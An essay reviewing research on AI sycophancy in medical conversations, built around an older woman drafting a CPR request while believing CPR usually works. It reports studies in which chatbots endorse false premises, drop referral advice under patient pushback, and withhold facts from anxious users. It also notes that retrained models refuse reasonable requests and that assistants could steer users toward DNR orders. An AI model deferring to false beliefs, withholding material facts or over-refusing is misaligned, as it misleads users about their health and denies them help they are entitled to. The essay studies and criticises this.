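The two studies differ partly because Cheng and colleagues chose many cases where the user was in the wrong. Many of Claude's users presumably had sensible plans, and agreeing with a sensible plan isn't sycophantic. Anthropic's classifier was also a Claude model and could have missed some errors. The 74-year-old's conversation, for example, contains a polite request and a competent draft, so the classifier would detect a problem only if it checked her passing remark against the survival rate for CPR.

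### What agreement does to people

Cheng and colleagues also tested how agreement affects users. In one experiment, 800 Americans each recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with an AI system for eight rounds. The system's replies supported some participants and disapproved of other participants' actions. Those who received support rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends than those who received disapproval.

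Participants also rated the agreeable system's answers as better, trusted it more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. They often described it as "objective" or "honest". In related experiments with invented quarrels, neither a friendlier tone nor being told that the reply came from software instead of a person changed how far people's judgement shifted, so labelling replies as AI-generated is unlikely to protect users.

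The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral version, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from each. The researchers left it out because people often took neutral replies as approval. Similarly, if an assistant writes the woman's request into her advance directive and says nothing about survival, she may reasonably take its silence as approval of her belief.

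Telling a patient that she is right about CPR survival rates might affect her less than telling her that she was right in a quarrel. People care about seeing themselves as good, and few take much pride in being right about a survival rate. But she does care about surviving, so she could still welcome the agreement and be persuaded by it.

### When the user is wrong about medicine

Her request has the same structure as those in *When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which asked five models to write text based on a false belief about drugs. For instance, a user might ask why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, when these are two names for the same drug. All five models could match the names almost perfectly when asked directly. Yet GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini complied with all 50 requests, and the smaller of two Llama models from Meta complied with 47. The larger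 Llama model did best, but refused only 21.

OpenAI and Meta released these models in 2023 and 2024, so the percentages don't describe current assistants. The study still shows that a model can have the right fact available and fail to use it when the user asks for something else. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* reports that widely used chatbots similarly repeated and elaborated on false medical details that researchers had put into their questions.

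A more recent test involved patients who resisted advice. Deeban Ratneswaran, a researcher at Guy's and St Thomas' hospitals in London, and colleagues wrote seven fictional cases of sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. Guidelines called for a specialist sleep study in every case. The trade magazine RT reports that the team ran 700 scripted conversations with free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok. The patient cooperated in half of them, while in the rest a patient with the same medical facts played down the symptoms and didn't want a referral.

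The chatbots recommended a specialist in all 350 conversations with cooperative patients, but kept to that advice in 225 of the 350 with reluctant patients. They dropped the correct advice in the other 125, which is 36% of the conversations with reluctant patients and 18% of all the conversations.

The chatbots kept to their advice least often in the most dangerous cases. They did so in 22% of conversations with a patient who had textbook severe symptoms, and in 32% with a man who had already dozed off while driving. If the team divided the conversations evenly between the cases, the rate for the other five patients was about 79%. The scripts may partly explain the gap, since a patient with obvious symptoms has more to deny and may have pressed the chatbot harder.

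According to epocrates' *AI chatbots cave under pressure on sleep apnea advice* (2026), the best chatbot kept to its advice in 85.7% of conversations with reluctant patients and the worst in 55.7%. Every error was in the direction the patient wanted. When chatbots accepted the false belief of a patient who was a driver and dropped the referral, they usually also left out the danger of driving, which was the fact most likely to change that belief.

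Models can also give way during longer arguments. In *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) put ten models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic under increasing pressure over several turns of medical conversation. The models changed their answers more readily on multiple-choice questions with clear answers than on ambiguous diagnoses. They might therefore give way on base rates, which are also matters of settled fact. But the difference may come from the format, since picking another option is easier than constructing a new diagnosis.

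### Pressure, and a test that would fit better

How a user talks seems to affect sycophancy nearly everywhere researchers have looked. Anthropic found sycophancy in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and 9% where the user didn't. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) found a larger difference in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They tested 14 models on 3,298 invented messages, labelling each user's claim in advance and counting agreement as a failure only if the claim called for correction or doubt. The average failure rate was 14% when the user seemed open to disagreement and 34% when the user didn't.

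The averages hide large differences between models. When the models had no information about the user, the best one failed on 0.2% of the messages and the worst on 48%. Rankings also change from test to test. Claude models were among the best in the Meta study, but Kim and colleagues found that Claude models resisted pressure less than OpenAI's models, and that Gemini models resisted it most. A user therefore can't tell from the developer's name, or from one good test result, whether an assistant will correct her.

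None of these experiments was designed to study users who overestimate a chance of success. The sleep apnoea patients come closest, because they also hold a comforting false belief about their health. But they argue against advice they have already received, while the woman with the directive mentions her belief in passing, before anyone has disputed it. An assistant could respond well to the patients and still fail her by never raising the subject.

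Researchers could run a better test cheaply by sending assistants three versions of the same request for help with a CPR statement. The user would say that CPR usually works in one version, say that it rarely works in another, and give no opinion in the third. Researchers could then check whether each reply mentions survival, whether the figure is right for the group it describes, and whether the assistant still writes the statement. In a second message, the user could object that her neighbour survived. Graders should mark down replies that press her to refuse CPR, because otherwise an assistant could score well by giving everyone a pessimistic answer.

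### Leaving facts out

Withholding is harder to measure than agreement, since someone has to decide which facts a good reply would have included. *How Claude 4.5 Haiku Adapts Medical Facts Based on User Personas* (Aiersilan, 2026), a university course project, took this approach with one small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It asked the model about four possible chest X-ray findings in the voices of 11 kinds of user, asking each question six times, for a total of 264 replies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded how many of the key facts each reply contained and whether it withheld information.

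| Share of key facts included (share of replies that withheld information) | Anxious | Calm | Demanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete novice | 80.8% (41.7%) | 86.9% (12.5%) | 96.2% (0%) |
| Informed layperson | 91.7% (12.5%) | 95.4% (4.2%) | not tested |
| Expert | 95.4% (4.2%) | 92.1% (0%) | 95.2% (0%) |
| Parent | 76.3% (58.3%) | 76.3% (58.3%) | not tested |

The remaining persona, a teacher, received 82.7% of the key facts. The model never refused to answer, so users had no sign that anything was missing.

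The results link these differences to anxiety only for some users, although Aiersilan concludes that emotion, and anxiety in particular, is their main cause. Being a parent made a bigger difference than being anxious. Among novices, 10 of 24 replies to the anxious user withheld something, compared with 3 of 24 to the calm user. But anxious and calm parents had identical scores, and the anxious expert received slightly more of the facts than the calm expert.

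Even the low scores for parents may not mean the model was hiding anything. One reply told a calm parent that most lung masses in children aren't cancer, and left out the 3-centimetre threshold doctors use to define a mass. Lung cancer is extremely rare in children, so this reassurance was probably accurate. If the grader used the same list of facts for every user, it would have penalised the model for adapting its answer to a child's case.

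This is weak evidence, because it comes from one model, with only 24 replies per persona and no human grading. The contrast between novices is still worth following up, because they asked about the same findings and differed only in how they came across. If the pattern holds for other models, a frightened person who asks about CPR may get fewer facts than a pushy one.

### Where the habit comes from

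The usual explanation for sycophancy is the way companies turn a text-predicting model into an assistant. People compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. The company trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict their choices, then adjusts the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people choose agreeable answers even slightly more often, the reward model can learn to favour them, and the assistant learns to give them.

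In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five leading AI assistants. In one large set of people's choices between answers, whether an answer matched the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of whether people preferred it.

The best-known case followed in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because the model had become excessively flattering. Germani and Spitale (2026), in *Complacent, Not Sycophantic*, explain that human raters had rewarded cheerful, supportive answers that avoided confrontation, and the reward model had learned to reward such answers too. They object to the word "sycophantic" because it suggests the model flatters people to gain something. They prefer "complacent", which they think directs attention to what developers choose to reward.

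The Meta study complicates the first step of this explanation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three sets of human choices and found only a weak preference for agreeable answers. In the set with the strongest preference, the chosen answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%. In the set with the weakest preference, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. People often favoured agreement most when the user was right.

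Raters were less consistent when the user was wrong. For mistaken claims about morals or relationships, raters in one set favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points, while raters in another slightly favoured the less agreeable one. These raters had different instructions and came from different places, so a company can presumably reduce the problem by changing which raters it uses and how it instructs them.

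A weak preference could still do damage. If most claims in the data are true, people will rightly reward agreement with them, and the model may learn to agree with false claims as well. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't train a model on these choices to test it.

The researchers also tested using an AI model as the grader, which is cheaper than paying people. They asked a model to write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and empathy. The criteria for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views", although nobody had asked for agreement. The researchers then trained copies of a small Llama model on criteria for 20 values, chosen because they seemed likely to favour agreement, and trained other copies on criteria for the opposite of each value. After 1,000 training steps, the copies trained on the original values agreed inappropriately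 with 39.9% of the test messages, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposites. The difference is small, but it appeared for all 20 values and grew throughout training.

### The cost of warmth

Companies also train assistants to be friendly, and this can make them less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, took 3,667 replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style without changing their content. They trained five models on the rewritten replies and asked each model factual questions before and after.

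The warmer models gave wrong answers more often, by 7.4 percentage points on average and by 8.6 points on medical exam questions. The gap widened to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and to almost 12 when the user expressed sadness. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which must describe worse conditions than these averages. A summary with the same title from the Oxford Internet Institute (2026) gives an example close to CPR: most models will say the claim that coughing can stop a heart attack is a hoax, but a warmer model might call coughing "an interesting response".

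Any retraining can harm a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style. These models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower than before to 3 points higher. The warm models did about as well as before on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest did worse on the knowledge test. Training for warmth seems to have changed how the models handled the questions without removing what they knew. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

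The researchers used a simple form of training, and companies may combine warmth and accuracy more successfully with better methods. Skilled doctors manage to combine them, so it should be possible in principle. But in the data that models learn from, kind replies may often avoid contradicting people. The 74-year-old's mistake would be most likely to go uncorrected if she wrote that she was sad and frightened and that at least CPR usually works.

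An assistant's memory can add to the problem. Many assistants keep notes about a user and place them before each new message. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised the average rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of a different person had little effect, so the models were probably adjusting to the information about the user. The profiles were tidy and described invented people, so real notes may have a smaller effect.

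### What reduces it

Telling an assistant not to be sycophantic helps somewhat, but other instructions work better. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 questions on which reasonable people disagree and turned each into matching statements, such as "I believe that couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds." They sent the questions and statements to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and two models graded the replies for sycophancy.

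Questions led to almost no sycophancy in the models' replies. Replies to statements scored 24 percentage points higher on the sycophancy scale, and scores rose further when the user sounded more certain. The researchers then told the models to turn any statement into a question before answering it. We can convert their results into the odds that a reply scores above any given level of sycophancy. Telling a model not to be sycophantic cut these odds by about 46%, having it rewrite the statement as a question cut them by about 62%, and having a separate model do the rewriting cut them by about 81%.

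The UK AI Security Institute, whose researchers did the study, advises users in a web summary to ask whether something is true instead of saying they believe it. This is good advice for people who have doubts, but the woman with the directive has no doubts that would prompt her to ask.

The automatic version might not help her either. Suppose she writes, "Could you help me word my request for CPR, since it usually brings people back?" Her request is already a question, so the instruction would leave it unchanged. A developer would need to make the assistant identify the belief inside the request and ask separately how often CPR brings people back. That seems worth trying, but Dubois and colleagues didn't test it. Their questions also had no correct answers, so the study can't show whether rewording makes replies more accurate.

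A second approach is to have the model consider what it would say if the user believed the opposite. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, tested this on six models with a measure that doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. For yes-or-no questions, it works roughly like this:

S = log₁₀ (share of "yes" answers when the user leans towards yes ÷ share of "yes" answers when the user leans towards no)

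A score of 0 means the user's opinion makes no difference. If a model answers yes to 80% of questions when users lean towards yes and to 40% when they lean towards no, the ratio is 2 and the score is about 0.3.

Telling models not to be sycophantic gave mixed results on this measure and made some models worse. Bhalla and Gligorić then gave the models ten worked examples in which the reasoning considered both the user's assumption and its opposite. With users who sounded certain, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 1.40 to 0.02. The model had been saying yes about 25 times as often when the user favoured yes, and the examples almost eliminated that difference.

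But Claude Haiku 4.5 already tended to disagree with confident users, and the examples lowered its score to −0.37. It then answered yes less than half as often when the user favoured yes as when the user favoured no. Such a model is still responding to the user's confidence instead of the evidence. It would probably contradict a woman who was certain that CPR usually fails, even though she would be right.

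Developers can also try to train models to be less sycophantic. Anthropic studied how users pushed back in relationship conversations and wrote artificial conversations based on what it found. Claude produced two replies to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles. Anthropic then tested its new models on the openings of real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships, and it improved on other topics too.

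Anthropic says it can't attribute the improvement to the new training data, because much else changed between the two models. The comparison may also be unfair to the older model, Opus 4.6, if the test included conversations it had already handled badly. Even so, the improvement on topics other than relationships is encouraging, since no company can write training examples for every false belief a user might have.

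Chen and colleagues also found that training a model to refuse requests on one subject affected how it handled others. Before training any models, they told GPT-4o that it could refuse, which raised its refusals of requests based on false claims about drugs from none to 31 of 50. Adding a reminder of the relevant facts raised them to 47. A developer can't supply the relevant facts for every conversation, so the team also trained two models on 300 examples of refusing such requests. GPT-4o mini had refused 12 of 100 similar requests about cancer drugs that weren't in the examples. After training, it refused all 100 and gave the correct reason in 79. The training also worked for requests based on false claims about singers, writers and places.

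The retraining also led the models to refuse some reasonable requests. Of 20 such requests, the retrained GPT-4o mini complied with only 15 and the Llama model with 12. Chen and colleagues consider this a good balance because the models explained their refusals. Twenty requests are too few to measure the rate precisely, but an assistant that turned down a quarter of reasonable requests would frustrate many people.

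The 74-year-old is entitled to ask for CPR whatever its success rate, so refusal would also be the wrong goal. Kim and colleagues noticed that replies built on "yes, but" differed in sycophancy from those built on "yes, and", and they suggest training models to maintain a disagreement while still helping. A model trained this way would write her request and also tell her that most people who receive CPR don't live to go home.

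## Where does respect for the user end and harmful agreement begin?

Suppose an assistant has told the 74-year-old that most people who receive CPR don't live to go home, and she answers that she wants it anyway. The assistant could write her request, or it could bring up broken ribs, then brain damage, then the strain on her daughter. All three points might be true, but by the third the assistant would be arguing with her.

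An assistant that never mentions survival makes the opposite mistake of leaving her to rely on a false belief. To avoid both mistakes, it has to separate the facts in her decision from the judgements that only she can make.

### Counting DNR orders

More DNR orders don't necessarily mean that patients are making better decisions. Researchers who test ways of telling patients about CPR usually count how many then refuse it. That measure is reasonable because code status is easy to look up, and because most patients start out too optimistic, so accurate information should change some of their minds.

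Suppose 100 patients all believe that 67% of people go home after CPR, when the true figure for them is 15%. Thirty would want CPR even with a 5% chance of going home, fifty only with a chance of 30% or more, and twenty only with a chance of 80% or more. Before being corrected, 80 choose CPR. If a doctor helps them understand the true figure, 30 choose CPR and 70 choose DNR, which is what they want once they know the odds.

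Suppose a second doctor gives the same figure but adds a video that exaggerates the injuries, which frightens 20 of the remaining 30 into refusing. The second doctor has 90 DNR orders and looks more successful, although 20 of those patients gave up a treatment they would have chosen with accurate information.

Nobody has shown that the videos in real trials do this, but a trial that mainly counts DNR orders couldn't detect it. The count can also fall when a doctor corrects a patient who is too pessimistic. A healthy woman who refuses CPR because she thinks it never works may drop her DNR order once she learns otherwise. The Cochrane review's measure, whether a choice is both informed and consistent with the person's values, works for all these patients. A developer who scored an assistant on how many users chose DNR would reward it for frightening users into that choice.

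People can also steer a choice without exaggerating anything. Scott Halpern and colleagues (2013) gave 132 seriously ill Americans one of three versions of an advance directive. In one version, the box for comfort-focused care was already ticked, and 77% of patients left it that way. In another, the box for prolonging life was already ticked, and 43% switched to comfort-focused care. With no box ticked, 61% chose comfort-focused care. An assistant that puts a DNR clause in its first draft and invites the user to remove it may have a similar influence.

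### Other people's quality of life

Some people survive CPR with a disability, and people without disabilities often misjudge what living with one is like. In 1994 Kenneth Gerhart and colleagues asked American emergency staff to imagine living with a severe spinal cord injury. Only 18% thought they would be glad to be alive, whereas 92% of people who had such injuries were glad. Lisa Iezzoni and colleagues (2021) surveyed 714 American doctors, and 82% thought that people with significant disabilities had a worse quality of life than other people.

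Disability advocates argue that doctors with this view can push disabled patients towards DNR orders while believing they are only giving medical facts. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, England's care regulator investigated reports that doctors had applied such orders to whole groups, including care home residents and people with learning disabilities.

The spinal injury figures don't show what the 74-year-old should want. Unlike a spinal injury, a cardiac arrest can damage the brain so badly that the survivor can't answer a survey. She might also refuse a life she would later have come to accept, and it isn't obvious that her future opinion should count for more than her present one.

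The figures show that "you wouldn't want to live like that" is a guess about values, and often a wrong one. The researchers' term "good neurological outcome" also mixes a measurement with a judgement. An assistant can say how many survivors need help with daily life and add that many people with serious disabilities rate their own lives highly.

### Mill's bridge

Philosophers distinguish soft paternalism from hard paternalism. A soft paternalist interferes with a choice only when the person is uninformed or isn't choosing freely. A hard paternalist will also override an informed, voluntary choice because it seems bad for the person. Few people would want an assistant to be a hard paternalist, but soft paternalism is more tempting because the woman with the directive is uninformed.

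The usual example of soft paternalism comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). A man is about to cross a bridge that an onlooker knows is unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill thought the onlooker could seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river.

In a less often quoted part of the passage, Mill adds that when harm is possible but not certain, others should warn the man and then let him cross, because only he can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk.

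CPR is like the second bridge. It fails more often than it succeeds, but nobody can say in advance that it will fail for her. An assistant helping with a form also has time to warn her. Mill's argument for seizing the man therefore doesn't justify refusing to write her request or withholding the draft until she changes her mind. Telling her the survival rate isn't paternalism in the strict sense, because she can still do everything she could do before.

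Soft paternalism can turn into hard paternalism if people call every choice they dislike "uninformed". A developer can check for this by testing the assistant on the opposite choice. If it questions users who want CPR because it "usually works", but immediately helps users who refuse CPR because it "never works", it is responding to the choice rather than the mistaken belief.

### What does this patient need to know?

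A person could always be better informed, so someone has to decide which facts matter. British courts used to leave that decision largely to the medical profession. A doctor who didn't mention a risk was usually not liable if a responsible body of other doctors would have done the same.

The UK Supreme Court replaced that rule in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the case of the diabetic mother whose obstetrician did not warn her about the risks of a vaginal birth. Doctors must now take reasonable care to tell patients about any material risk of a treatment and about reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to think it significant, or if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would.

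The court declined to set a percentage above which a risk becomes material. Nadine Montgomery's son suffered brain damage after his shoulders got stuck during birth. Even when a baby's shoulders got stuck, the risk of that kind of brain damage was below 0.1%. A risk that small can still matter if the harm is terrible and there is a safer alternative. The judges also warned that doctors don't fulfil their duty by bombarding a patient with technical information she can't reasonably be expected to grasp.

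The ruling is about doctors, but it is a good guide to what an assistant should mention. Under the first part of the test, the chance of going home after CPR is clearly material to someone writing a CPR request. Applying the second part requires knowing something about the person. A woman who dreads losing her memory needs to hear about the risk of brain damage, while one who cares only about living to see her grandson's graduation may not. An assistant often won't know which of these concerns a user has until it asks.

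### Why the risk of steering is larger with AI

A model that leans towards do-not-resuscitate (DNR) orders would affect everyone who asked it about them, whereas a doctor with the same leaning affects only their own patients, and a colleague may lean the other way. The model may also be more persuasive than the doctor.

Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. They compared AI systems with laypeople, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their own issues, researched them beforehand, practised for hours and could earn £1,000 bonuses. In the final experiment, an AI system was more than three times as effective as professional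 canvassers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

The experiments were about public issues and charity, so we can't assume an equally large effect on decisions about CPR. The explanation for the effect is more worrying than its size, because the AI systems did better mainly by supplying more information, faster. When the researchers limited an AI system to human writing speed and message length, coached experts could match it.

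An assistant could therefore steer the woman while seeming only to inform her, by giving her more true facts on one side than she could weigh. This is a reason to keep the correction short. One survival figure followed by a question leaves her more room to disagree than eight paragraphs about complications would.

Covert persuasion seems to be much weaker than open persuasion. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes a field experiment in which a chatbot quietly argued against users' opinions on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. After eight weeks, opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 51st, and the margin of error extended down to zero. A single open conversation moved opinions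 about ten times as far, enough to move the same person to roughly the 63rd percentile.

This is somewhat reassuring for anyone worried that a slight slant in an assistant's everyday answers will slowly change what people think. It is less reassuring for advance directives, because the 74-year-old brings up CPR herself and discusses it directly, so her conversation is more like the open one.

An AI assistant's persuasiveness can also help people. Velez and colleagues cite nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. If assistants can shift beliefs held that stubbornly, they can probably correct a user's mistaken belief about a survival rate, but they could also talk the user out of CPR.

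### What makes agreement harmful

Agreeing with a user is often right, and so is being kind to her. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) counts a reply as sycophantic only if it meets three conditions. The user must signal a belief, a preference or a view of herself. The reply must move towards it, either by agreeing openly or by carrying on as if it were true. The reply must also be less truthful, critical or complete as a result, so warmth alone doesn't count.

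An assistant that writes the CPR request without comment meets all three conditions. The woman said that CPR usually brings people back, the assistant carried on as if she were right, and it left out a correction she needed. Li and colleagues call this "premise endorsement" and regard it as a form of sycophancy that is subtle because the reply may contain no false statement.

Their rule identifies sycophancy but not how serious each case is, which they rate separately. They have so far tried the scheme on only 48 examples. If the woman had got the year of her husband's operation wrong in passing, an assistant could ignore the error without doing harm. Harmful agreement is a narrower category, in which an assistant defers to the user on a question of fact despite having good reason to think she is wrong, and a choice depends on the answer.

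By this definition, an assistant that accepts her values isn't agreeing harmfully. If she says that any chance of seeing her grandson graduate is worth broken ribs, she has made no factual error for the assistant to correct.

### When does a choice hang on the fact?

We can make this more precise with a decision threshold, which is simpler if we count the harm from CPR in every attempt, since survivors have broken ribs too. Let C be that harm, G the value the person places on success, and p the chance of success. On average the attempt is worth pG − C to her, so she should choose it when p is greater than C/G.

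Suppose a patient believes CPR has a 67% chance of success when the real chance is 15%. If success is worth 20 times the burden of CPR to her, she should choose CPR whenever its chance of success is above 1/20, or 5%. Both numbers are above 5%, so she should choose it whether or not anyone corrects her. If success is worth only three and a third times the burden, her threshold is 30%, so she would choose CPR if she believed 67% but refuse it if she knew the real chance.

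The formula can also be used to calculate how much she loses by mistakenly choosing CPR. If her threshold is 30%, the attempt has an expected value of 0.15 × 3.33C − C, or about −0.5C, so her average loss is half the burden of the attempt itself.

| Lowest chance at which she would want CPR | Choice if she believes 67% | Choice if she knows it is 15% | Average loss from the false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
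| 5% | CPR | CPR | none |
| 16% | CPR | No CPR | 0.06C |
| 30% | CPR | No CPR | 0.5C |
| 60% | CPR | No CPR | 0.75C |
| 80% | No CPR | No CPR | none |

Suppose a user overestimates her chance of surviving CPR. Correcting her changes her choice only if her threshold, the lowest chance at which she would want CPR, lies between the true chance and the one she believes. If her threshold is 16%, just above the true chance, CPR is nearly worth it to her anyway, so she loses almost nothing by being wrong. She loses the most when her threshold is just below the chance she believes.

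An assistant can't see her threshold, and she may not know it either, since few people have considered how many broken ribs they would accept for another year of life. The formula also treats success as a single outcome, but she might go home well, go home with brain damage, or die after a month in intensive care. An assistant that tried to work out G and C for her would be replacing her values with its own guesses.

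An assistant doesn't need to know a user's preferences to correct her belief. It can tell her the fact and ask whether this changes what she wants. If she would accept a 5% chance of success, she will say no, and she has lost a minute. If she needs at least 30%, she has avoided a choice she would have regretted.

The Swiss trial gives a rough idea of how often this would help. About one patient in eight made a different choice because their doctor had the new training, and on average patients found the discussion barely more disturbing. The training covered much more than a survival figure, and some of those patients may have felt pushed, so a single sentence from an assistant could change fewer choices. But telling people takes little effort and causes little distress, so it would be worthwhile even if it changed the choice of only one user in fifty.

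### How much to press

The threshold test shows when a correction could matter, but not how firmly an assistant should make it. That depends partly on the stakes. An assistant doesn't need to correct someone who overestimates her chance of winning a pub quiz. But if someone is about to turn down surgery for a curable cancer because she believes a diet cures most people, the assistant should tell her she is wrong, even if she only asked for recipes.

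Whether the decision can be reversed also matters. The woman can change her directive while she is well enough, but not after she loses consciousness. Because she can still change it, the assistant has a reason to state its view calmly and leave her to think.

If doctors resuscitate someone who would have refused, they can often withdraw treatment later, but if they let someone die who wanted CPR, they can't undo it. This is a good reason to make CPR the default when nobody knows what a patient wants, and to be especially careful not to talk anyone into a DNR order, but it is a weak reason to leave an optimist uncorrected. The woman might want to spare herself the weeks in intensive care that can come before treatment is withdrawn, and spare her daughter a terrible decision.

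The strength of the evidence limits how firm an assistant can be. Suppose a user believes her chance of success is 67%, and the assistant knows only that it is between 5% and 25%. The assistant can plainly tell her she is wrong, because 67% is outside that range. But if a founder thinks she has a 60% chance of still being in business in five years, and the assistant's own estimate is 30% to 70%, it can't tell her she is wrong and can only ask how she arrived at 60%.

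How much the assistant should say also depends on what the user has asked for. If she asks how often CPR works, it should answer. If she has asked for something else, it should still correct her, but only in a sentence or two. If she has knowingly declined to hear the figures, it should leave them out.

### Hard cases

The most urgent case is a man who types that his father has just collapsed and asks whether CPR usually works. He should start compressions whatever the survival rate, and reading about it would delay him. The assistant should tell him to call an ambulance and push hard and fast on the centre of the chest. It can truthfully say that this gives his father the best chance, without saying that CPR usually works.

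A fit man of 55 asks for help wording a DNR order because CPR "never works". Suppose he thinks it has a 2% chance of working, the real chance is 15%, and he would want it if the chance were above 5%. By refusing CPR he gives up an attempt worth 0.15 × 20C − C, or 2C, a bigger loss than any in the table. An assistant should correct him as readily as it corrects the 74-year-old. If it leaves his belief uncorrected because a DNR order sounds like the wise and humble choice, it is steering him toward that choice.

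A harder case is a disabled man who uses a ventilator and wants to record that he should receive every treatment. He says that doctors keep asking him about DNR orders and that he likes his life. He has said nothing false, and reciting grim statistics to him would repeat what he is complaining about. But most people overestimate how often patients survive after CPR, so he may too, and keeping the facts from him because he is disabled would be condescending. An assistant that offers survival figures to everyone who wants help with a CPR request can offer them to him in the same words, and let him say no.

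A user's right to take risks also matters less when someone else bears them. A daughter may insist that her father is a fighter and will recover, and ask for help with an email demanding that doctors continue treatment. Mill would let her cross a dangerous bridge at her own risk, but here the risk is her father's. An assistant should be more willing to bring up his chances of recovery, and to ask what he would have wanted, than if she were deciding for herself. It should still help with the email, because she may be right about him and is entitled to be heard.

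Other people may also rely on what the assistant writes. Suppose the founder wants to remortgage her house to open a restaurant, and asks for a loan application stating that restaurants like hers hardly ever fail. She can decide how much she is willing to lose, together with her husband if they both own the house. But the bank may rely on the claim when it decides whether to lend. The assistant can write a strong application without the claim and explain why it was left out.

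In each of these cases, the user may hear the odds and carry on as before. The assistant should then help, unless she has clearly misunderstood them. If she comes back in six months with a diagnosis of heart failure, she has a new decision to make, and it would be reasonable to mention the odds again. Otherwise, repeating them would pressure her without giving her new information.

### What OpenAI tells its models to do

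OpenAI publishes its rules for its models in the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the latest version on 29 October 2026 and described its guidance as organised around a small set of values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

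*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages on paternalism from the new version, in which OpenAI warns that a model undermines people's agency if it privately decides what they "really" want. OpenAI says the model should instead consider how a person might respond to relevant information or overlooked consequences, and raise these when appropriate. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the person would eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

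This is close to the threshold test. If the woman seems likely to refuse CPR once she knows the odds, that is a reason for the assistant to tell her the odds, but not to write a DNR order or to write her CPR request less carefully.

Mowshowitz finds the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, but complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Several rules in the version OpenAI (2025) published a year earlier bear on the woman's request. That version counts deliberately withholding information as lying by omission if the information "would materially change the user's understanding of the truth". It also forbids white lies, even to make someone feel better, and requires the facts in an answer to stay the same however the user phrases the question.

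The omission rule, like the one in *Montgomery*, depends on materiality, but it differs in two ways. The court asked what would matter to the patient, while OpenAI's rule covers what would change the user's understanding of the truth, which could include facts that have no bearing on her choice. OpenAI's rule also applies only to deliberate withholding, so a model that drafts the request without detecting the false belief hasn't broken it, although the woman is no better off. A British doctor must also disclose risks that they should have realised mattered to the patient.

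OpenAI may have dealt with some of this since then. Its *Model Release Notes* mention an August 2026 update that clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, such as the woman's.

The 2025 version also covers what to do when a user disagrees. If a conversation seems to conflict with the user's long-term goals, the model should point this out briefly and respectfully, then accept the user's decision once she understands the concern. In one example, a user insists that the Earth is flat, and the assistant's approved reply is that the scientific consensus disagrees but that it isn't there to persuade anyone. That seems right here, since little depends on the shape of the Earth for most people. For CPR, the assistant should also make sure the user knows what depends on the fact before moving on.

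Another example goes too far in the other direction. A user who is fed up with work plans to quit the next day and asks for a resignation letter. The disapproved reply simply writes it. The approved reply reminds the user of an earlier goal of saving for a house and pauses before drafting anything. This makes the user argue for help, which is closer to seizing the man on the bridge than to warning him. A better reply than either would write the letter and mention the house above it.

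OpenAI is more permissive when the disagreement is only about values. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and making the user answer ethical questions first would break the rules. Many people would object far more strongly to a tobacco company than to a resignation. OpenAI presumably treats the two cases differently because the person resigning may be forgetting one of their own goals, while the tobacco entrepreneur is ignoring someone else's.

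One rule could make it harder to correct people well. Under the 2025 version, models should express their uncertainty in ordinary language rather than percentages, unless someone asks for numbers. The rule applies to a model's doubt about its own answer, so it shouldn't stop a model from quoting a published survival rate. But a model might apply it too widely and tell the woman that survival is "unlikely", which she could read as 5% or 30%.

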